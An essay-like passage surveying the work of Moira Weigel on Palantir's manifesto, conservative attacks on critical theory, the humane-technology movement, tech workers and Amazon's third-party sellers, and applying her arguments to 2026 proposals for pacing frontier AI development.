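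Adorno's original concept fits better. In April 2026 Palantir condensed the book into a 22-point manifesto, which opens with the claim that Silicon Valley owes the country "a moral debt". The solemn phrase makes a choice of customers sound like an obligation, and leaves out that the government pays Palantir for its services.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Palantir's manifesto had 32 million views on X within days. It argues for universal national service, for AI as the deterrent that will replace nuclear weapons, and for a role for technology companies in fighting violent crime. DW pointed out that Palantir sells its products to law enforcement agencies. The Dutch political scientist Cas Mudde called the manifesto "Technofascism pure!" In *Power without accountability*, Moynihan sympathizes with some of its points but objects to the overall picture, in which the American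 government and its technology allies dominate without answering to anyone. His objection is more useful than Mudde's label because it holds whether or not the manifesto is fascist.

In the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University, the sociologist Roger Burrows treats the manifesto as a coherent worldview. He traces it to Girard, Schmitt and three other sources, and argues that this philosophy is inseparable from the software Palantir supplies. Burrows may be right about the worldview, but Leslie's evidence is a reason to be careful about Girard's place in it.

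Weigel and Anthony Burton, a media researcher at the University of Amsterdam, were due to discuss the manifesto on May 12, 2026, in an online event announced in The Philosopher's *Two Events this week*. The questions in the Meetup listing were whether Karp's training in the Frankfurt School is reflected in the manifesto, and whether the result is a version of technofascism. No recording or transcript of the event seems to be public.

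Karp supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and said he would vote for any Democrat against Trump in 2020, and Gurr notes that he still presents himself as a "progressive". Weigel's argument does not depend on his being insincere. But we can learn little about what Palantir does from his party preferences, and more from the contracts and the book.

### Why the right attacks critical theory

Karp is unusual among the tech right because he studied the Frankfurt School sympathetically. Most of the American right knows the school as the source of "cultural Marxism", and Weigel has spent several years researching why conservatives talk about it so much. Her articles "The Authoritarian Personality 2.0" (2022), "Hating Theory" (2023) and "Hating Theory Today" (2026) are part of this research.

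In *Hating Theory*, Weigel (2023) traces the current story about "cultural Marxism" to the end of the Cold War, and particularly to the conservative activist William Lind. In Lind's version, the First World War embarrassed Marxists because workers fought each other instead of refusing to fight. Marxist intellectuals then gathered in Frankfurt, planned to bring down the West through its culture, and took the plan to American universities when they fled the Nazis. The story echoes Nazi propaganda, and hardly anyone has ever called himself a cultural Marxist.

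Critical race theory (CRT), by contrast, is a real school of thought. American legal scholars founded it in the late 1970s to study racism built into laws that appear neutral. The news media rarely mentioned it before conservatives took it up. Until September 2020 the phrase never appeared in more than four American news stories on any one day. In June 2021 it appeared in 2,856 stories.

Weigel analyzed ten books published between 2020 and 2022 to find out how conservatives explained critical race theory to each other. She chose them by sales, Amazon reviews, the authors' institutions and the attention they received from other conservatives. The eleven authors included Fox News hosts, think-tank fellows, evangelical Christians and former academics who considered themselves liberals. She expected the books to repeat the old story about cultural Marxism, resemble one another closely and quote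 few theorists directly.

She was right about the first two and wrong about the last. All ten books presented CRT as a form or direct descendant of cultural Marxism, but many had hundreds of footnotes, and she gave up listing the thinkers they cited because there were too many. Ignorance of the texts therefore couldn't explain the hostility. Weigel calls their practice "hate-reading", a way of communicating in which people define themselves and their audience against the content they reject. They treat a theorist's admission of Marxism as proof of the plot and the lack of one as proof of concealment, so no quotation could count against their argument. They also write about theory as if it were alive, calling it a virus or something that Marxists "spawned".

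The vagueness of "theory" helps hold a coalition together, because its members can oppose it without agreeing about what is wrong with it. For example, several authors call CRT a religion, which suggests to readers who think of themselves as liberals that it is irrational, and to Christians that it is heresy.

The right's critics hate-read too. In 2021 the radio host Mark Levin, promoting his book *American Marxism*, repeatedly called the Frankfurt School the "Franklin School". Critics on Twitter mocked him, many without reading the book, and Weigel thinks they gave it free publicity. The book had sold more than a million copies by September. She admits that one might call her own method hate-reading too.

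Weigel's finding that all ten books tell the same story, despite their different audiences, is solid. Her finding that the authors cite and praise one another is weaker, because she picked books partly for that reason. She first left out Jonathan Butcher's *Splintered* because of its low sales, then restored it when she noticed that other authors cited him. Her claim that shared antipathy binds readers together is plausible, but she borrows it from theorists of emotion, and a study of books can't show what readers felt.

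In *Hating Theory*, a 2025 lecture at Princeton, she brought this research back to Silicon Valley by adding prominent venture capitalists and chief executives to her cases. She argued that their hate-reading differs from the pundits' in feeling and purpose, and that hostility to theory helps to form alliances "up the network". Thiel and Sacks formed an early alliance of this kind with *The Diversity Myth*, which attacked the vagueness of the word "multiculturalism" and gained them allies among national conservatives.

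### How far the industry has moved

Adrian Daub, whose *What Tech Calls Thinking* appeared in the series that Weigel's magazine helped publish, argued in 2026 that a few billionaires, not the industry as a whole, have radicalized. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) likewise describes the New Right's Silicon Valley backers as an elite, naming Thiel, Elon Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen.

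Weigel's evidence about ordinary employees mostly agrees with Daub. In 2020 she wrote that Silicon Valley had long supported Democrats, and that many of its chief executives still held the older mixture of liberal and free-market values. She could name only a few right-wing engineers. The best known was James Damore, whom Google fired in 2017 over a memo about its "ideological echo chamber". The memo's endnotes included the cultural Marxism story. She also reported that far-right publishers claimed a large following in the industry, but they had reason to exaggerate.

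Her emphasis still differs from Daub's. He asks how many people in the industry have changed their minds, while her work on Thiel concerns what a small group can do when nobody else has changed theirs. Thiel could fund Hawley without persuading any engineers at Google. Palantir's employees could resist more directly because the company needed their labor, but when they objected to its work for ICE, Karp and Thiel responded by defending that work more loudly.

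## Humane tech, tech workers, Amazon sellers and the AI debate

Unlike Palantir's leaders, some people in the industry responded to the public anger of those years by admitting that something had gone wrong. The best known was Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. In May 2018, Weigel and her husband Ben Tarnoff, a co-founder of *Logic*, argued in the Guardian essay *Why Silicon Valley Can't Fix Itself* that his kind of reform could leave the companies more powerful than before.

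### The case against humane technology

Humane technology is a reform movement of former industry insiders who want products redesigned so they stop exploiting users' attention and weaknesses. Harris argues that companies funded by advertising earn more when people look at their screens for longer, so they compete to exploit weaknesses that everybody has. Pulling down to refresh a feed works like a slot machine because it only sometimes brings a reward. An endless feed removes the points where a reader would naturally stop. He thinks self-control is not much help when a thousand engineers are working against it. He wanted designers to respect how people intend to spend their time.

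Tarnoff and Weigel argue that these design choices are a symptom of a deeper problem, that "a few billionaires" own and control the systems people now use to conduct their personal and civic lives. Designers build features that hold attention because the business depends on it, so changing the features without changing who owns the systems would not address the cause.

Tarnoff and Weigel also reject the idea of a human nature that technology should respect. Humane technologists want to align technology with humanity, but they argue that the two have never existed apart, because people make tools and the tools change what people can do. Tarnoff and Weigel borrow the word "cyborg", a hybrid of animal and machine, from the biologist and philosopher Donna Haraway, and cite research suggesting that the human hand evolved to handle stone tools. If human nature keeps changing along with technology,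 it can't provide a fixed standard for judging technology. They also see a political danger in requiring engineers to align their products with "humanity", because somebody has to define it, and a small group of experts will probably get the job.

Real Life's *The Perfect User*, an essay by three scholars of media and design in New Zealand, has a good example of this danger. An app called Intent Launcher replaces a phone's colorful icons with plain text and promises to put users "back in control". It suggests sorting other apps into "Distractions", which include Facebook and YouTube, and "Essentials", which include the workplace chat program Slack, so messages from work count as essential regardless of what the user thinks of her job.

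Tarnoff and Weigel didn't expect this sort of reform to hurt the companies much. In early 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, adopted Harris's slogan "time well spent". Tarnoff and Weigel saw this as a business strategy, since people who scroll less and talk to friends more may give Facebook better data. They predicted that superficial changes would calm some of the public's anger and "make Silicon Valley even more powerful".

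They ask instead who owns and runs the machines. They want to democratize technology rather than humanize it, and suggest a worker-owned Uber, a user-owned Facebook and a socially owned "smart city" like the one Barcelona was developing.

### Replies to the essay

Some of the best replies came from writers who had their own doubts about the Center. In The Frailest Thing's *Cyborg Discourse is Useless*, the technology critic Michael Sacasas agrees that companies will probably absorb humane design and profit from it, but he thinks that calling people cyborgs doesn't help them judge any particular machine. Tarnoff and Weigel concede that some technologies are bad for us, and Sacasas asks how they could know this without some idea of what people need. He also looked up the article about stone tools, according to which nobody can directly determine whether the hand evolved for toolmaking. In any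 case, the process it describes took many millennia, and a parent worried about a phone needs a standard for children as they are now.

A writer on Patheos defends the cyborg idea, arguing that the long history of people and tools changing together can inform choices about new tools. That seems right, but learning anything from that history still requires a view of what is good for people.

In The Frailest Thing's *Technopoly and Anti-Humanism* (2018), Sacasas quotes a reply by Nicholas Carr, another critic of the industry. Carr argues that humanist critics such as Lewis Mumford and Hannah Arendt taught people to notice how technology acts on them, and so gave them more say over it. He also doubts that public ownership of personal data, which Tarnoff had proposed in an earlier article, would solve the problem. A government might abuse the data, he argues, and even an honest one would be running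 a system built to watch and steer people.

Harris has a good answer to the charge that he ignores power. By 2019 he was saying that he had tried to change Google from the inside and failed, and that only pressure from governments, shareholders and the press had moved the companies. He wanted the law to hold them to the duties of a therapist or lawyer, who knows far more than the client and must not exploit that advantage. *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, by his colleagues at the Center for Humane Technology, proposes governing AI through laws, cultural norms and product design together. They expect public demand to produce laws, and legal liability to make companies design safer products. They also want to stop AI from concentrating power in a few companies and individuals. This meets much of the 2018 criticism, though liability law does not change who owns the companies. Harris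 also still counts small personal acts, such as turning a phone's screen gray, as part of what he calls "the human movement".

Tarnoff and Weigel could drop their claim about human nature without losing much, because someone who believes people have fixed needs can still object to a few owners deciding how to meet them. Sacasas also objects that "society as a whole" may not want what Tarnoff and Weigel want, and this objection is harder to avoid. Many people seem content to trade their data for convenience.

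### Voices from the Valley

Tarnoff and Weigel's next project, *Voices from the Valley* (2020), showed that the people who work in the industry don't agree about this either. It consists of seven anonymous interviews with a start-up founder, a Google engineer, a data scientist, a technical writer, a public relations professional, a cook and a massage therapist. Anonymity let them speak despite the nondisclosure agreements common in the industry. Tarnoff and Weigel complain that companies allowed only the people at the top to talk to the press, which made them seem to speak for everyone.

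In *Our Silicon Valley, Ourselves*, Kneese traces the format to Studs Terkel's *Working* (1974), a collection of more than a hundred interviews with Americans about their jobs. She also connects the format to "workers' inquiry", a Marxist practice in which workers examine their own conditions as a step toward organizing. She notes that Tarnoff and Weigel trimmed the interviews to suit *Logic*'s style. Discussing another book, she asks who such writing makes workers visible to, since anyone who has visited a tech campus has seen the janitors.

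The massage therapist describes engineers' backs that feel like "a single slab of marble". According to The Nation's *The Hidden Workers of Silicon Valley*, she developed arthritis from working on them. She once brought in her daughter, a fifth grader interested in coding, to meet a female engineer. Everyone in the engineering area stared at them, and she felt she had done something wrong. She was a contract worker, as were many people at these companies. In 2019 Google had about 121,000 temporary and contract workers and 102,000 full-time employees. The Google engineer says this arrangement makes everybody's work harder, because contractors keep leaving and some can't see the company's code.

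The cook's account fits the 2018 essay best. After the cooks formed a union, their managers stopped speaking to them "like peasants", even before the union had a contract. Their treatment improved once they had some power over their managers, without anyone redesigning anything.

The data scientist, whose profession builds the kind of statistical models AI depends on, is much less sure that control should change hands. This interviewee expects power in the industry to stay concentrated, isn't certain that anyone should discourage that, and proposes high taxes and a basic income to make it acceptable. The public would share the money under this plan, but the same people would keep making the decisions. Tarnoff and Weigel deserve credit for printing a view so far from their own. Seven interviews can't show how many workers hold this view, but some workers might well give up control of the industry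 if they gained it.

### Amazon's sellers

In her next study, *Amazon's Trickle-Down Monopoly*, Weigel (2023) examined a group outside the companies: third-party sellers, the independent merchants who sell through a marketplace such as Amazon's. These sellers account for more than half of what people buy on Amazon. One analyst cited in Jacobin's *Amazon Increasingly Sets the Conditions of Global Commerce That Everyone Else Operates* (2023) estimated that about six million were active in 2021.

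Weigel interviewed forty current and former sellers in the United States, Singapore, Hong Kong and mainland China. She had started with Amazon's engineers, but each knew only a small piece of the system. In Tech Won't Save Us' *How Amazon Reshapes Small Business to Serve Itself*, she gives the example of an AI system that decides which search results to show in each country, according to local product safety laws. She came to think that a single mother in North Carolina, who bought goods at Target to resell on Amazon, understood the marketplace better than its engineers. She told Hendrix (2023), in *The People Powering Amazon's Trickle Down Monopoly*, that she and a friend had collected contact details for at least 5,000 sellers and written to some at random, but this didn't work at all. She relied instead on personal introductions, which took months.

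The English-speaking sellers divided Amazon's history into the same three periods. In the "Old Times", from 2000, Amazon was little more than a catalog. It sent merchants customers' names and addresses, sometimes by fax, and the merchants shipped the goods themselves. The "Wild West" began around 2010. By then Amazon had opened its warehouses to sellers, and they usually had to use its delivery service for their goods to qualify for Prime, its fast-shipping subscription. Anybody could now start a business without a stockroom, and the financial crisis had left many people needing the income. The "Jungle" followed in about 2015, after Amazon opened the American marketplace to sellers abroad and Chinese manufacturers arrived in large numbers.

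Weigel argues that because people with so little in common agree on the dates, Amazon's decisions must have changed all their lives abruptly. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since she met many of her interviewees through the same introductions and they may have picked up the same stories. But the dates also match changes in Amazon's rules, so she is probably right.

Weigel had expected to meet shopkeepers who used Amazon to get online. Nearly everyone she met had built a business specifically for Amazon, and most made more than 90 percent of their sales there. Two sellers compared the work to day trading. Sellers' places in the search results are practically their brands, and Amazon can take them away. When Amazon suspends an account, the seller can't get back the goods in Amazon's warehouses, and the seller's ranking falls. Several sellers lost more than a million dollars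 in revenue while trying to find a person at Amazon who could explain what had happened. Amazon also takes a growing share of each sale. An analysis of sellers' accounts in 2023 put it above half, while the last solid figure Weigel had heard was about 35 percent.

Sellers pass much of this pressure on to each other. A merchant from Shandong told Weigel about Chinese handbooks that advise beginners to copy Amazon and sell at a loss for up to six months to climb the search results. Rivals then have to match those prices or drop down the page. Many sellers feared unfair suspension by Amazon, as well as abusive tactics by competitors, which they doubted Amazon would stop. Weigel had expected to hear constantly that Amazon copied successful products, but hardly any sellers raised it, and those she asked took it for granted. Some sellers kept so much stock in their garages and apartments that their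 homes resembled small Amazon warehouses.

Weigel calls this a "trickle-down monopoly". Amazon's size attracts sellers with the promise of a share of an enormous market, but also leaves them exposed to every change Amazon makes. She argues that Amazon became powerful more by recruiting and restricting small businesses than by destroying them. According to Semafor's *How Amazon turned small businesses into day traders*, some sellers objected to the idea that they are all victims, and some did very well.

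The report also shows a gap in the 2018 essay, which treated ownership and control as nearly the same thing. Amazon's sellers own their businesses but have very little control over them. A worker-owned company that reached its customers through somebody else's marketplace could end up in the same position.

Two later articles extend this research. *Notes Toward a World Systems Theory of Platforms* (2025) is about goods made in China and India and sold on Amazon. World-systems theory explains the wealth of some countries by their trade with poorer ones. In *From Amway to Uber* (2026), Weigel and L. D. Cameron look for the origins of what they call "sponsored entrepreneurship" in older businesses such as Amway, whose distributors are nominally independent.

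### Weigel on AI and the 2026 pacing proposals

Weigel has said little about AI in public. Her Harvard University page lists new developments in AI and machine translation among her interests, but none of the selected publications on the page is mainly about either. She usually mentions AI in passing, as in the Karp essay, where she suggests that data analytics can be a kind of jargon. She seems to have published nothing on the public debate about whether advanced AI could cause catastrophe or escape human control, and what to do about it. Anyone who applies her 2018 argument to that debate is therefore making an inference, and she might not agree with it.

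The AI industry's own call for limits is an obvious test case. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Thiel's former co-author David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to benefit themselves.

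Parts of the 2018 argument apply well to Anthropic, which sells the technology while describing its danger and drafting the remedy. Proposing regulation may make Anthropic look responsible while it keeps building, much as "time well spent" did for Facebook. Amodei opposes a general pause, and after a wait of 60 or 90 days the same companies would still own the models. Large companies can also afford risk assessments more easily than small competitors. Sacks also suspects the companies' motives, but his complaint could equally support no new rules, while Tarnoff and Weigel wanted the public to take control.

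Other parts don't fit. Zuckerberg kept every decision about Facebook for himself, whereas Amodei is asking for a law that would let officials overrule Anthropic on what it most wants to do. That would transfer real power, though to a government agency rather than to "society as a whole", and much would depend on who ran it. The open letter came from employees, the people *Voices from the Valley* was meant to let speak. The claim about human nature is beside the point, because one can worry about losing control of a machine without a theory of what makes us human. That claim applies better to the Center for Humane Technology's *Reclaiming Our Humanity Today*, which presents five mandates for AI as a way to "preserve our humanity".

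### Who benefits and who is right

The main objection to the kind of criticism Weigel practices is that showing where a belief comes from, or whom it serves, doesn't show that it is false. Even if Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic, the danger could still be real, just as house fires are a real danger even though fear of them helps people sell smoke alarms.

The dispute over the label "TESCREAL" is an example. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined it for a loose group of beliefs and movements popular in Silicon Valley, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism holds that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Torres considers the bundle dangerous and compares it to a religion. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions that people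 in Silicon Valley share even when they disagree. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will lead to deaths, but both expect AI to shape much of the future.

Brennan argues that the real disagreement with Torres is about facts. People who think AI might kill everybody within 30 years will worry about AI, and others will worry more about climate change. Brennan goes a little too far in saying that philosophy hardly matters, since people who care more about distant generations will make larger sacrifices to avoid a small risk. But a serious chance of extinction within 30 years would alarm almost anyone, whatever their philosophy. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research but rejects the beliefs of many others who want one.

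A critic in Weigel's position can reply that she is asking who decides, not whether the risk is real. The 2018 essay allows this reply because it calls the humane technologists' diagnosis "incomplete", not false. Someone could believe everything Amodei says about the danger and still ask why Anthropic should help write the rules, or whether people outside the companies will get to see the evidence.

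The reply holds only if the critic keeps the two questions separate. A critic who also claims that the companies have exaggerated the danger because they profit from it needs evidence about AI as well as about the companies. The size and timing of the risk also affect who ought to decide. If the danger is two years away, there may be no time for the broad public control that Tarnoff and Weigel wanted, and emergency powers for officials are easier to defend. A danger fifty years away leaves time to build a more democratic form of control.
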